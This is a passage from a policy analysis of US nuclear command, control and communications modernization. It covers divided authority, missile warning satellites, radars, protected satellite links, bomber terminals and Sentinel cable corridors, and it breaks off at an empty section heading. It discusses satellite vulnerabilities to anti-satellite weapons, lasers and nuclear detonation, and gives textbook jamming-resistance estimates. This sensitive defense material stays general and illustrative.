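In January 2026 Hays wrote that "too many responsibilities remain divided" despite the Air Force's weapon system, the designation of the STRATCOM commander and the Enterprise Center. He worries that the division makes it harder to integrate the parts, work toward a common goal and set priorities. The department is also trying to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services for conventional war, and NC3 has to fit in with that effort. Hays fears that nuclear requirements could lose out to other goals.

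Cortino and Murphy were somewhat less critical in May 2026. They blamed "unclear and divided responsibilities" for the continuing struggle to speed up modernization, but said the 2018 decision had partly relieved the problem and that the enterprise had slowly consolidated its work. They added that the programs were still over cost and behind schedule.

Those overruns are weak evidence on this question, because programs with one clear owner run late too. The long wait for AEHF's terminals is stronger evidence, because it involved two parts that needed each other. Most of that delay came before 2018, though, so it helps show that the problem was real but is much weaker evidence about whether Mattis's remedy has worked.

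Officials have answered such criticism mainly by pointing to the reforms. Since 2018 STRATCOM has described its commander as the single operational commander for NC3. William Bailey, then the Air Force's acting acquisition chief, said in January 2026 that the service was telling its new portfolio executives, "You own this mission set." But the STRATCOM commander is responsible for the system's performance without controlling the money, while a portfolio executive manages programs but cannot decide what the whole system needs. The Air Force spokesperson's admission also supports the critics on one point. If portfolio leaders lacked control over their own staffing and contracts until 2026, authority was divided within a single service as well as among several.

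Purdy offered a better defense of the present arrangement, though he was not speaking specifically about NC3: "No one can possibly own an entire kill chain," meaning the sequence of steps from detecting a target to striking it. Most NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, so giving all of them to a nuclear command would create new divisions on the conventional side. A bomber's radio has to fit the bomber, which is a good reason for the same service to buy both. STRATCOM would also need its own large contracting staff to take over the buying.

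This is a persuasive argument against moving every program into one office, but a less persuasive one for leaving the STRATCOM commander without any direct control over money. Congress could, for example, let the commander block a service from cutting an NC3 program, or give the command a modest fund for fixing mismatches between programs. Either change would leave the services in charge of their contracts, though they would lose some flexibility in how they spend their own budgets.

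## Replacing the missile warning satellites and upgrading the radars

The Department of Defense is buying four direct successors to its present missile warning satellites and also building networks of smaller satellites in lower orbits. Both efforts are late. Lockheed Martin finished the first successor in January 2026, but it still appears to have been on the ground in early December.

### How an infrared satellite detects a launch

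Water vapor and carbon dioxide in a rocket's hot exhaust plume radiate strongly at a few infrared wavelengths. The same gases in the lower atmosphere absorb those wavelengths, so a satellite sensor tuned to one of them picks up little sunlight reflected from the ground or low clouds, and the plume stands out against a dark background. But the air also hides the plume until the missile has climbed above the thickest part of the atmosphere. Sensors can detect a launch sooner at wavelengths that pass through air more easily, but they also pick up more clutter from fires and sunlit clouds.

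Software compares successive images to find a bright point that moves the way a missile does. One satellite can measure only the direction to the plume, so analysts have to estimate its distance from what they know about how missiles fly. Two satellites viewing the plume from different angles can locate it in three dimensions. After the motor burns out, gravity largely determines a ballistic warhead's path, so computers use the missile's last position and speed to project where the warhead will land.

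This projection does not work for a hypersonic glider, which separates from its rocket and then flies through the upper atmosphere, where it can turn. Its speed at burnout limits how far it can go but does not reveal its target. Air friction heats the glider, so it emits infrared, but much more faintly than a rocket plume.

Ground radars detect a glider late because it flies low. Ignoring the slight bending of radio waves, a radar can detect an object at height *h* out to a ground distance of *R* arccos(*R*/(*R* + *h*)), where *R* is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 kilometers. A warhead 1,000 kilometers up comes over the horizon about 3,400 kilometers away. A glider 50 kilometers up comes over the horizon about 800 kilometers away, and at four kilometers per second it would cover that distance in a little over three minutes. Tracking a glider throughout its flight requires sensors above it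 that are close enough to detect a faint target and numerous enough to keep it in view.

### What each orbit offers

The light a telescope collects from a source falls with the square of the distance. The table uses this rule and the geometry of the horizon to compare three orbits. The medium and low altitudes are illustrative round numbers, and the last column is for the same telescope looking straight down from each orbit.

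| Orbit | Altitude | Share of the Earth's surface in view | Light collected, compared with geosynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geosynchronous | 35,800 km | 42% | 1 |
| Medium | 10,000 km | 31% | 13 times |
| Low | 1,000 km | 7% | about 1,300 times |

A handful of geosynchronous satellites, which match the Earth's rotation, can watch most of the world continuously. They have a poor view of the far north and no view above about 81 degrees of latitude. Satellites in highly elliptical orbits cover the far north. Each one passes quickly over the southern hemisphere and then spends hours high above the north, so two of them can take turns watching it.

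A satellite in medium orbit is closer to its target than a geosynchronous one and still has a wide view, but radiation trapped in the Earth's magnetic field is a greater hazard to its electronics. Low orbit is best for detecting faint objects. Even at the edge of its view, about 3,700 kilometers away, the low satellite in the table would collect roughly 90 times as much light as the geosynchronous one. But it passes over any one place in minutes, so continuous coverage takes dozens of satellites that can pass the tracking of a target from one to the next.

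Higher orbits and larger numbers protect satellites against different kinds of attack. A missile fired from the ground would need hours to reach geosynchronous orbit but only minutes to reach low orbit, and the satellites that Russia and China have destroyed in tests were in low orbit. An attacker could also try to dazzle a sensor with a laser or maneuver another spacecraft close to it, and these methods would have to succeed only a few times against a small group of large satellites. Losing one of two geosynchronous satellites removes half of that group, whereas losing four from a network of 72 removes less than 6 percent. The main exception to this advantage of numbers is a nuclear detonation in low orbit, which could damage many satellites at once. That is a good reason to use several orbits, since an attack that works in one may not work in another.

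### Two generations of large satellites

The Space Force has retired its oldest generation of missile warning satellites, the Defense Support Program, which first launched in 1970. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the last two satellites took part in a military exercise in early September 2026 and then moved to a disposal orbit.

SBIRS has six geosynchronous satellites and two sensors on classified satellites in highly elliptical polar orbits, by MeriTalk's count. Next-Gen OPIR will have two geosynchronous satellites from Lockheed Martin and two polar ones from Northrop Grumman. The Space Force had planned one more but dropped it, and lawmakers asked for a deeper analysis of that decision (Albon, 2023, *Congress queries Space Force plan for fewer missile warning satellites*). The case for fewer satellites depends on the new sensors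 being more capable, the SBIRS satellites lasting, and satellites filling the lower orbits in time.

The first launch has been delayed repeatedly. Under the 2018 contract, Lockheed Martin was set to launch in 2023 (Insinna, 2018, *Sprint toward new missile-warning satellites begins with first contract award to Lockheed*). By August 2021, when the design passed its critical review, the date was 2025, and Space Systems Command (2021), the Space Force organization that buys these satellites, described the program as still on schedule. In February 2024, Albon (2024) reported in *Missile warning payload delay could push back 2025 launch plans* that a late sensor from the contractor RTX could delay the launch. That December, Lockheed Martin (2024) still described the satellite as on track for 2025. Six months later, the launch had slipped to March 2026 at the earliest, and program officials blamed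 development problems and a backlog of launches (Breaking Defense, 2025, *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026*).

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, reported that the earliest launch date had slipped again, to October 2026. The contractor had completed the satellite four months late, and a crowded launch schedule was now holding it up. The program office says the program is within its cost and schedule limits and attributes the remaining delay to outside causes. That account is fair for the months since January 2026, but most of the delay since 2018 came from building the satellite, which was finished at least two years after its original launch date.

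GAO's other findings suggest that the sensor and its software are the hardest part. The subcontractor for the sensor payload reported a cost overrun of about $340 million, which it attributed to complex software and engineering problems. Testers found so many faults in the flight software that the company added staff and began working around the clock, seven days a week. But all 18 technologies that GAO tracks as critical were mature by July 2025, and cybersecurity tests that year produced no significant findings. Neither satellite has any slack in its launch schedule, however, so a problem in fitting the parts together would probably cause another delay.

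The polar satellites are closer to plan. Launches are still scheduled for September 2028 and September 2030. Northrop Grumman finished heat and vacuum tests on the first sensor assembly in January 2026. GAO notes some risk from late parts and from the propulsion module, for which the program is lining up alternate suppliers. The program now allows 18 months between the first launch and initial operational capability, when a basic version of the system is ready for use. That puts initial capability in 2030 and full capability in 2032.

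By April 2026 Lockheed Martin's contract for the two geosynchronous satellites had reached about $8.2 billion, according to SatNews (2026). GAO values the two phases of the polar contract at $2.2 billion and $1.89 billion. The contracts total about $12.3 billion for four satellites, or about $3 billion each. That includes years of design and testing, so another satellite of either type would cost less than the average.

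### A finished satellite waits for a rocket

In late 2025, *USSF-57 (NGG-1)*, a page on the launch-tracking site Next Spaceflight, listed Vulcan as the rocket for the first geosynchronous satellite. Vulcan, which is built by United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, has had a bad year.

On February 12, 2026, one of a Vulcan rocket's four solid rocket boosters malfunctioned. The core stage made up for the lost thrust, as it had after a similar failure in 2024, and the rocket delivered its Space Force payloads, according to *ULA's Vulcan Gets USSF Payloads to Orbit Despite Another SRB Anomaly* (2026). Vulcan did not fly again for nine months. Its next flight was to carry 40 internet satellites for Amazon, according to Spaceflight Now's *United Launch Alliance announces mid-November return to flight for Vulcan rocket* (2026). It launched on November 15 and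 failed about ten minutes later, Smith (2026) reported in *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails*. It was the first mission ULA had ever lost, and it led to Vulcan's third grounding, according to Aviation Week's *ULA's Vulcan Rocket Is Grounded For Third Time*.

The Space Force had already moved six national security launches to SpaceX in October, according to SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026). If the warning satellite is one of the six, its launch no longer depends on Vulcan's return to flight. If it is not, a launch in 2026 is very unlikely. The move avoids the problems with Vulcan but makes the military more dependent on SpaceX. Novelly (2026) argues in *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"* that future military missions need several reliable rockets.

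The United States has missile warning from space despite the delay, because SBIRS is still operating. But SBIRS has to last longer, and the older satellites are no longer a possible fallback.

### Why the ground software matters

Warning satellites send image data to the ground, where operators need software to turn it into reports of missiles in flight. The Space Force is developing a new ground system, FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), which includes antennas to receive the data and software to control the satellites and process the images. The Space Force wants FORGE to handle data from several kinds of satellite, so that each new type does not need a separate ground system.

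If this software is late or incomplete, even a working satellite delivers less than it could. For example, if a satellite can both scan a whole hemisphere and stare at one area to catch short, faint missile launches, but the ground software can process only the scanning data, watch officers gain little from the staring sensor. Something similar happened with SBIRS. Its first geosynchronous satellite launched in 2011, years before the ground system could make full use of the satellite's staring sensor.

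GAO describes a milder case in a military weather satellite. It already supplies useful data, but its full operational capability slipped by a year because of ground control, user connections and other factors outside the satellite program's control.

GAO warned in 2020 that the ground system might not be ready in time for the first Next-Gen OPIR satellite, according to Defense Daily. By August 2025 the satellite had passed tests simulating launch and space conditions, and Lockheed Martin (2025) was testing the satellite's connections with various ground systems. The connection tests can show that data and commands get through, but not that the software can use everything the sensor collects or keep up during a large attack. Launch delays have given the ground teams more time.

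### The low and medium networks

Officials have described Next-Gen OPIR as a bridge to a system with many more satellites, which two Space Force organizations are building. Space Systems Command is buying satellites for medium orbit in batches called epochs, and the Space Development Agency (SDA) is buying satellites for low orbit in batches called tranches. SDA's Tracking Layer carries the infrared sensors, and its Transport Layer relays data between satellites and to users. SDA wants every point on Earth to be in view of at least two tracking satellites at all times, which would allow the three-dimensional tracking needed to follow gliders.

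The table compares the dates for each group's first launch, drawn mainly from GAO's July 2026 assessment.

| Satellites | Orbit | Earlier date | Date as of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-Gen OPIR, 2 geosynchronous | Geosynchronous | 2023 | October 2026 or later |
| Next-Gen OPIR, 2 polar | Highly elliptical | No recent change | September 2028 |
| Epoch 1, 12 satellites | Medium | September 2026 | May 2027 |
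| Tracking Layer, Tranche 1 | Low | April 2025 | May 2026 or later |
| Tracking Layer, Tranche 2 | Low | No recent change | April to June 2027 |
| Tracking Layer, Tranche 3, 72 satellites | Low | First target | April to June 2029 |

The word "bridge" is only partly accurate, because if every program kept to its dates, much of the new design would be in orbit before the bridge was finished. The first medium-orbit satellites and the second low-orbit tranche should launch more than a year before the first polar satellite, and the second polar satellite should launch after the start of Tranche 3. There is still a reasonable case for the large satellites, since the newer networks have also slipped and are unproven in operation. Giving up the polar satellites now would make Arctic coverage depend on those networks.

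The medium-orbit program office attributes its delay to parts shortages, long waits for components and trouble fitting them together. Circuit boards have been one bottleneck. The 12 Epoch 1 satellites will launch in two groups of six, at least nine months apart, so the second group is due in February 2028. One of the program's two critical technologies, the laser terminals that link the satellites, failed early tests. The program office says it is delivering Epoch 1 with terminals that meet their specifications. It also says Epoch 1 is not required to exchange data directly with SDA's satellites. Tracks from the two networks would therefore have to be combined elsewhere, most likely on the ground, which makes the ground software more important.

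SDA blames the 13-month delay to its Tranche 1 tracking satellites in low orbit on late laser terminals and sensors and on the difficulty of integration. Contractors completed tests of networking and encryption between their satellites in September and December 2025, about two years after SDA had planned. GAO had reported earlier that SDA had not yet shown in space that laser terminals from different makers could communicate with each other.

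SDA launched more Tranche 1 satellites in July 2026. *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster* (Jewett, 2026) reported in August that the agency was checking the satellites in orbit much faster after a slow start. Tranche 1 contains both communications and tracking satellites, so progress with the tranche does not necessarily mean progress with its infrared sensors. SDA expects the first operational demonstration of the tracking satellites in January 2027.

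When GAO reported, Tranche 2 launches were due to start within a year, but one of the three satellite contractors had not yet passed its critical design review. Space Systems Command has ordered two launches for 18 tracking satellites built by L3Harris. Under a separate order, it is paying SpaceX $178.5 million for two launches of tracking satellites built by Sierra Space. At about $89 million, each launch costs far less than a large warning satellite.

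### Buying the next batch before testing the last

GAO's main criticism of both networks is that the Space Force commits to new satellites before it has tried out the previous ones. Space Systems Command signed its first agreement for Epoch 2 in May 2025, two years before Epoch 1 is due to fly. The agreement was for 10 satellites from BAE Systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. SDA awarded the Tranche 3 contracts in December 2025, 13 months before the planned demonstration of Tranche 1.

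If the January 2027 demonstration shows that the sensors lose faint targets against warm ground, engineers might correct the problem with new software. If they cannot, it would be too late to change the hardware on the first Tranche 2 satellites, which would be only months from launch. SDA could still change the design of the Tranche 3 satellites, which would be more than two years from launch, but it would have to renegotiate contracts it had already signed.

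Both organizations defend the overlap by saying it is faster. SDA says it follows a commercial model in which each tranche adds to the last without being delayed by its results. Space Systems Command says feedback from Epoch 1 has already shaped the architecture of later purchases, and that lessons from SDA led it to plan a longer, 42-month schedule and earlier payments for parts that take a long time to obtain. Before launch, program managers can learn about design and manufacturing, but not how well the sensors track real targets.

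Finishing every test of one batch before ordering the next would also carry risk. If a batch takes three and a half years to build, years could pass between launches while the older satellites wore out. The overlap is easier to defend for small satellites, where one poor batch is a limited loss, than for a system with only two satellites in geosynchronous orbit. This approach also depends on the Space Force acting on bad results when they arrive. Users told GAO that they had little insight into how SDA sets its priorities, which makes it harder for them to press for changes.

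### Upgrading the radars

The Space Force still needs ground radars, because dual phenomenology requires a second kind of sensor. The main early warning radars are phased arrays, with thousands of small antenna elements fixed to a large flat face. A computer steers the beam by changing the timing of the signal across the elements. Because the antenna doesn't have to move, one radar can search the horizon and follow many objects almost simultaneously. Unlike a single infrared satellite, it can also measure distance directly, using the delay of the echo, which is about a fiftieth of a second for an object 3,000 kilometers away.

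The department has chosen to upgrade the radars. Contractors installed new computers, software and receiving electronics at Clear, Pituffik, Fylingdales and the sites in Massachusetts and California, and kept much of the existing structure. These upgrades made the radars' tracks more useful for missile defense as well as for warning. The radars in North Dakota and on Shemya Island date from the 1970s.

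Upgrading the existing radars costs less than building new sites, and technicians can repair a radar in person, which they cannot do with a satellite. But old power supplies, cooling equipment and antenna parts can still take a radar out of service after its computers have been modernized. The Defense Department's Inspector General reported on sustaining the early warning radars in August 2024. New electronics also cannot change a radar's location or the distance to its horizon, so low-flying gliders and missiles from the south remain hard for the present sites to detect.

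### Sensors shared with Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the missile defense plan that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would use many of the same sensors. Intercepting a missile requires continuous and more precise tracking than warning of one does, and the Tracking Layer and the upgraded radars can support both. SDA raised the number of Tranche 3 tracking satellites from 54 to 72 in response to military demand and says the tranche will spread missile defense capability faster. The president's order also called for a Custody Layer of satellites that would track targets continuously. SDA set up a program for it in May 2025. As of GAO's July 2026 report, the program had no funding, and officials could not say how or when it would proceed.

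## Replacing the communications links: satellites, terminals and missile-field cables

After sensors detect an attack and the president chooses a response, the order has to reach the forces. The Space Force has ordered the first two of a new generation of satellites to carry such orders, and the Army Corps of Engineers is preparing to bury thousands of miles of new cable in the missile fields. Much less is public about the terminals that would connect bombers to the satellites.

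### What makes a satellite link "protected"

A jammer drowns out a weak signal with a strong one on the same frequency. Communications satellites are good targets because signals fade over the long distance to them and anyone can work out their positions. The military calls a link "protected" if it is designed to resist jamming and eavesdropping. A link for nuclear orders must also keep working despite the effects of nuclear explosions. Real performance figures are classified, so the numbers below come from textbook formulas and illustrative values.

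AEHF terminals transmit to their satellites at about 44 gigahertz, in the extremely high frequency band. The wavelength there is about 7 millimeters, which lets a small antenna form a narrow beam. A beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's diameter, so a one-meter antenna in geosynchronous orbit would receive signals from a spot on the ground about 250 kilometers wide. At 300 megahertz, the same antenna would receive signals from the whole visible face of the Earth, including any jammers there. Narrow beams also make terminals on the ground harder to detect, because less of their signal reaches enemy receivers.

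The satellite and the terminal also change frequency together many times a second in a secret pattern, a technique called frequency hopping. A jammer without the pattern has to spread its power over the whole band. The link can withstand jamming power at the satellite of up to about *W*/(*R* × *M*) times the signal's power there. Here *W* is the width of the band in hertz, *R* is the data rate in bits per second, and *M* is how far each bit must stand out from the jamming for the receiver to read it. The table assumes a band 2 gigahertz wide and an *M* of 10.

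| Data rate | Roughly enough for | Jamming the link can withstand, compared with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 75 bits per second | A slow text message | 2.7 million times |
| 2,400 bits per second | Compressed voice | 83,000 times |
| 8 million bits per second | Video | 25 times |

Messages sent at a low data rate survive more jamming because the transmitter puts more energy into each bit. A coded nuclear order is short enough to send at the slow end of this range, but a video conference needs a higher rate. A jammer that concentrated its power on part of the band would be more effective than the table suggests. Designers respond by spreading each piece of the message across many hops and adding error correction, which reduces the data rate further.

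AEHF satellites decode the signals they receive and transmit fresh copies, so they do not amplify jamming and pass it on. Because they also relay messages directly to one another, an order can travel from the United States to the other side of the world without going through a foreign ground station that an enemy could destroy.

The high frequency also helps signals get through after a nuclear explosion. Absorption in the disturbed upper atmosphere, measured in decibels, falls with the square of the frequency, so a 44-gigahertz signal loses roughly 20,000 times fewer decibels than a 300-megahertz signal. The satellite's electronics must also survive the radiation, and radiation-hardened parts cost more and usually perform worse than the newest commercial ones. Heavy rain weakens extremely high frequency signals, which is one reason to keep other kinds of link.

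### From AEHF to Evolved Strategic SATCOM

AEHF has only six satellites, each weighing more than six tons, and its ground-station software came after the first launch, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Brings Acquisition Reforms to New Nuclear Command and Control Program*. In the 2000s the Department of Defense considered buying fewer AEHF satellites and moving early to a laser-linked system with far more capacity. It canceled that system in 2009, before the technology was ready.

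The department was more cautious with the next replacement, Evolved Strategic SATCOM. In 2020 the Space Force paid Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to develop competing designs and prototypes. In July 2025 Space Systems Command awarded Boeing $2.8 billion for the first two satellites, with options for two more. Boeing beat Northrop Grumman for the contract, according to Defense Daily's *Space Systems Command Gives Nod to Boeing Over Northrop Grumman*.

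The first two satellites average $1.4 billion each, including development. The command expects all the satellites together to cost about $12 billion but did not announce how many it would buy. It will pay Boeing's costs on the first four, so the government carries most of the risk of an overrun. It plans to buy later satellites at fixed prices, which puts more of the risk on Boeing. But the command may award those contracts without competition, which would put Boeing in a strong position to negotiate the prices.

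The first four satellites are meant to support initial operational capability, while global coverage with "enhanced Arctic capability" depends on satellites bought later. Geosynchronous satellites cover the Arctic poorly, so until the later ones arrive, bombers and submarines there will need separate polar payloads or other links.

Space Systems Command's announcement did not include a delivery date. GAO found in July 2026 that major weapon programs take more than 12 years on average to deliver an initial capability. At that pace, counting from the 2020 prototype contracts, ESS would deliver one in roughly 2032 or later, when the oldest AEHF satellite would be about 22 years old. ESS could beat the average because the companies have already demonstrated prototypes. But GAO's *DOD Satellite Communications* (2025) cites more than a decade of GAO reports on cost and schedule overruns in military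 satellite communications.

Outsiders also have less public information about ESS than they once did. GAO's annual assessment had a separate entry for ESS in 2021, but the June 2025 and July 2026 editions did not, even though they covered the warning satellites and a related group of tactical communications satellites in detail.

ESS shows some signs of progress. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request includes $1.8 billion for ESS research and development, and the Space Force has already sought money for parts with long lead times for the third and fourth satellites, according to HigherGov's *Evolved Strategic SATCOM (ESS)*. The Space Force has also chosen Sphinx Defense to finish a prototype of the mission planning software, under a $287 million agreement described in Space Systems Command's *Space Force advances Evolved Strategic SATCOM with Mission Planning Phase 3 award*. Planners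 need this software to divide a limited supply of beams and channels among users. If the software is ready before launch, ESS will avoid one of AEHF's problems. But terminals could easily be late again, as they were for AEHF, because each service buys its own while the Space Force buys the satellites, ground system and encryption.

### Should nuclear orders have their own satellites?

AEHF serves both nuclear and conventional forces. The Space Force is now partly separating these roles, with ESS for nuclear command and a family of "protected tactical" satellites for other forces. In June 2026 it ordered the first two satellites of one tactical program from Viasat and Intelsat for a combined $437.7 million. Both are small and can maneuver in geosynchronous orbit. Viasat's will support initial operations no earlier than 2029, according to Defence Blog's *US Space Force orders first PTS-G maneuverable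 anti-jam satellites* (2026).

The separation is incomplete. Space Systems Command says ESS is meant to serve nuclear forces "from peacetime through conflict", but also to let national leaders command US forces in general. It intends to share ESS with allies, as it already shares AEHF. National leaders would probably use the same hardened link in conventional and nuclear crises, since one can turn into the other.

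Carrying nuclear and conventional communications on separate satellites could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If China jammed a satellite during a naval war to cut off American ships, and that satellite also carried nuclear orders, US commanders might think China was preparing a nuclear strike and trying to block retaliation. Cleobury and Mennesson (2025), in *NC3 Satellites and Strategic Stability*, warn that the growing vulnerability of nuclear command satellites makes such unintended escalation more likely. They want states to commit not to target these satellites. That commitment would be easier to honor if the satellites did little else, because an attacker would give up little by leaving them alone.

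There is also an engineering reason to put tactical and nuclear communications on separate satellites. Most tactical users want more capacity, while nuclear commanders want links that survive almost anything. A satellite that serves both has to carry expensive hardening for traffic that may not need it.

On the other hand, sharing satellites with nuclear forces gives conventional forces some protection, because an enemy that fears nuclear escalation may hesitate to attack those satellites. Separating the two removes that protection and leaves an enemy planning a first strike with fewer targets to hit. Heavy everyday use also reveals faults, and a satellite reserved for nuclear orders would be used less.

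Separate satellites help most in a conventional war that both sides want to keep conventional, and they do little against a deliberate first strike. A conventional war seems more likely, which favors separation, but only if ESS has enough satellites and enough backup links to survive a first strike.

### The dispute over commercial satellites

Companies now operate thousands of communications satellites in low orbit. These satellites offer high data rates, and an enemy would find it hard to shoot them all down. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Department of Defense has sought to use commercial systems in future improvements to nuclear command. The Space Force already buys communications from low-orbit networks, including SpaceX's Starshield. Its fiscal 2027 request for such services is $1.56 billion, nearly as large as the request for research and development on ESS. But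 that money is for military communications in general, so it does not show that the department plans to send nuclear orders over commercial satellites.

*Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk* (Shabbir, 2026), an opinion article published by SpaceNews in April, opposes using commercial satellite networks for nuclear command and control. Shabbir, a researcher in Pakistan, accepts that these networks add backup routes and flexibility, but warns that civilian satellites would become military targets. Shabbir also warns that a nuclear-armed state might interpret an attack on them, or even an accident, as the start of a nuclear strike, and that leaders would have little time to find out whether it was.

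Shabbir proposes four remedies:

- governments should formally classify satellites that support nuclear command as strategic infrastructure, even if companies own them;
- states should develop norms against attacking them;
- private operators should have to meet rules on encryption and disclosure;
- states should notify one another about incidents in space.

The argument about escalation is plausible, but the article offers little evidence of how far the mixing has gone in the United States. Several of its examples, such as GPS and the infrared warning satellites, are government systems that also benefit civilians. Its main American example is the effort to connect sensors and commanders across the services, which it says "may be connected" to nuclear decisions. The proposal to classify satellites also carries a risk, because a public label that might deter a cautious enemy would show a determined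 one which satellites to hit.

In *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, a study for the Atlantic Council, Hays and Mineiro (2024) worry that the department's move to large numbers of satellites may not give nuclear command enough priority. SpaceNews quoted their estimate that a high-altitude nuclear explosion would raise peak radiation in parts of the belts around the Earth by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Most or all low-orbit satellites not specifically hardened against radiation would then fail within weeks to months.

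Satellites that last for weeks could still carry a first order, unless they were close enough to the explosion to be disabled immediately. They would be of little use in a long war, one of the situations planners now worry about. Commercial satellites are therefore much easier to justify as an extra route than as a replacement for ESS. Sending a copy of an order over a commercial network can only improve its chances of arriving, as long as the hardened links remain. Encryption would stop the company, or a hacker inside its network, from forging an order, but not from delaying or blocking the copy. It also would not address Shabbir's concern, because even a backup route gives an enemy a reason to attack the network.

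### The terminals, and the bombers that had to wait

FAB-T, the Air Force's main program for terminals that can follow a protected satellite's hopping pattern, has one part for command posts on the ground and in aircraft and another for bombers. Putting a terminal on a bomber is harder because the antenna has to stay pointed at a satellite while the aircraft turns, and engineers have to find room, power and cooling that other equipment on the aircraft also needs.

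Air & Space Forces Magazine reported on a GAO review from the mid-2010s that covered seven nuclear command programs, including FAB-T. GAO credited the department with progress but found that it had deferred development of the bomber terminals by several years. The later stages of some other programs were not yet funded. GAO made no recommendations, so the review gave the public no list of promised fixes to track.

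The deferral left bombers relying on older links, mainly ultra high frequency satellite radio, high frequency radio and very low frequency receivers. An enemy can jam ultra high frequency links more easily, and a nuclear explosion disturbs them far more. High frequency radio reaches beyond the horizon by bouncing off the upper atmosphere, which a high-altitude nuclear explosion would disrupt. Very low frequency signals hold up best, but a bomber can only receive them, so its crew could not use them to acknowledge an order, report damage or ask a question.

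How much the missing terminals matter depends on the bomber's mission. A crew with a planned mission mostly needs to receive one short message, and several imperfect routes may be enough for that. But commanders can also recall bombers or send them to new targets, and for that they would need a dependable link to aircraft that might be thousands of miles away. The missing terminals would weaken this ability, which is the bombers' main advantage over missiles.

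The current status of the bomber terminals is unclear from the public record. General Cotton's 2024 statement about terminals covered only command posts. GAO's last two annual assessments both assess the B-52's new engines and radars, but neither has a separate entry for FAB-T.

Two of the other programs in GAO's review serve bomber crews. The Global Aircrew Strategic Network Terminal receives emergency action messages at air bases and passes them to crews waiting near their aircraft. If this link fails when an attack is minutes away, the bombers may not get off the runway, however good their cockpit terminals are. The Common Very Low Frequency Receiver gives aircraft a newer way to receive very low frequency signals. At an illustrative rate of 50 bits per second, a 1,000-bit message would take 20 seconds to arrive. As with the bomber terminals, the department publishes little about how many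 of either system are in service.

GAO's list also included an upgrade to the emergency receivers in Minuteman launch control centers. A crew there may get its order by satellite or radio, but the command then has to travel to missiles that can be many miles away.

### New cables for the missile fields

Minuteman launch centers communicate with their silos mainly through the Hardened Intersite Cable System, a network of buried cables. The cables also carry information about each missile's condition and security back to the launch centers. Burial protects them from weather, most sabotage and some of the effects of a nuclear attack. If an attack cuts the cables, the airborne launch crews provide a backup by radio.

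The Air Force plans to lay new fiber-optic cable for Sentinel, Minuteman's successor. Fiber can carry much more data than old metal cable. Because glass does not conduct electricity, the fiber does not pick up the surge from an electromagnetic pulse, though the electronics at each end still need shielding.

Most of the public information comes from notices to construction companies. The work is planned to begin at F.E. Warren Air Force Base, whose missile field covers parts of Wyoming, Colorado and Nebraska. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sources Sought Announcement of Ground Based Strategic Deterrent Utility Corridor* (2025) describes 1,500 to 2,500 miles of underground routes that would connect the launch facilities, launch centers and a wing command center, mostly along the existing cable system. At the time, the Corps was considering a completion date of 2031. In 2026 it invited proposals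 for the work, which is worth up to $1.7 billion and may be divided among several companies.

Getting access to private land may be harder than laying the fiber. The Air Force has permanent rights to 1,575 miles of cable route at F.E. Warren, but the strip is only 16.5 feet wide, according to a notice carried by FedOps (2026). That is enough room for a buried cable but not for the machinery and piles of earth involved in installing it. The notice calls timely agreements with landowners the program's "central challenge." Contractors will also be digging near cables that still connect live nuclear missiles, and careless digging could damage those cables.

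Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana comes next. In April 2026, Childers's presentation *USACE Sentinel Program* (2026) told an engineers' conference that the Corps still had no date or price for the base's cable corridor. By August, the Department of Defense estimated the price at $1.4 billion to $2.0 billion in its *Sources Sought Announcement / Industry Day for Sentinel Utility Corridor* (2026). An automated summary that accompanies this notice on a contracting website lists the corridor's length as 1,750 to 2,225 miles, its depth as at least six feet and its funding period as fiscal 2029 to about 2033. Those details are less certain than the price, which appears in the notice itself.

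The Malmstrom network is probably the one described in Army Recognition's *U.S. Plans $2 Billion Underground Network for New LGM-35A Sentinel ICBM* (2026), since the headline figure matches the top of the Malmstrom estimate. If so, the $2 billion would cover one of the three missile fields. The estimates for F.E. Warren and Malmstrom total $3.1 billion to $3.7 billion. The Corps also plans a corridor at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, but Childers gave no date or cost for it, and the Corps does not expect to seek bids for most of the major buildings there until fiscal 2032. The Malmstrom notice was market research, so the government had not yet committed to building that network.

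Problems in the wider Sentinel program make the cables harder to plan. The Air Force is still restructuring the program after a severe cost overrun, and GAO cautioned in July 2026 that the program faced considerable uncertainty, including over its design, according to Defense Daily. If engineers move a launch site or change the equipment inside it, the Corps may have to change the cable's route or connections. In 2025, the Corps had already cited "evolving project requirements" as a reason to build the F.E. Warren corridor in phases.

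For Malmstrom, the Corps proposes to choose a builder mainly on qualifications and then develop the design with it. This should make late changes easier to absorb, but it gives up some of the price competition that a finished design allows. It also still leaves Northrop Grumman responsible for building the Sentinel weapon system and the Corps for the cable corridors, so someone has to make sure that the two meet in the right place and work together.

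Tolman (2026) reported in September, in *New Sentinel missile system will bring major changes to F.E. Warren*, that the Air Force has begun to dismantle parts of the Minuteman system. The dates suggest that the three fields will switch over years apart, with old cables still in use at some bases after others have moved to fiber. The 2025 notice *Missile Field Cellular Communications* describes a 5G network that the Air Force is also considering, for the security and maintenance crews who drive between the sites. It would carry sensitive but unclassified voice, data and images, so it would not replace the cables, which carry launch commands.

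## Replacing the airborne command posts and relay aircraft

If an attack destroys command centers and cuts cables, the United States can still direct its nuclear forces from four E-4B and 16 E-6B aircraft. The Air Force is converting second-hand Boeing 747s to replace the E-4B. The Navy is converting new C-130J transports to take over one of the E-6B's two missions. The Air Force has not yet announced an aircraft for the other mission, which includes sending launch commands to land-based missiles.

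### Three jobs, two kinds of aircraft

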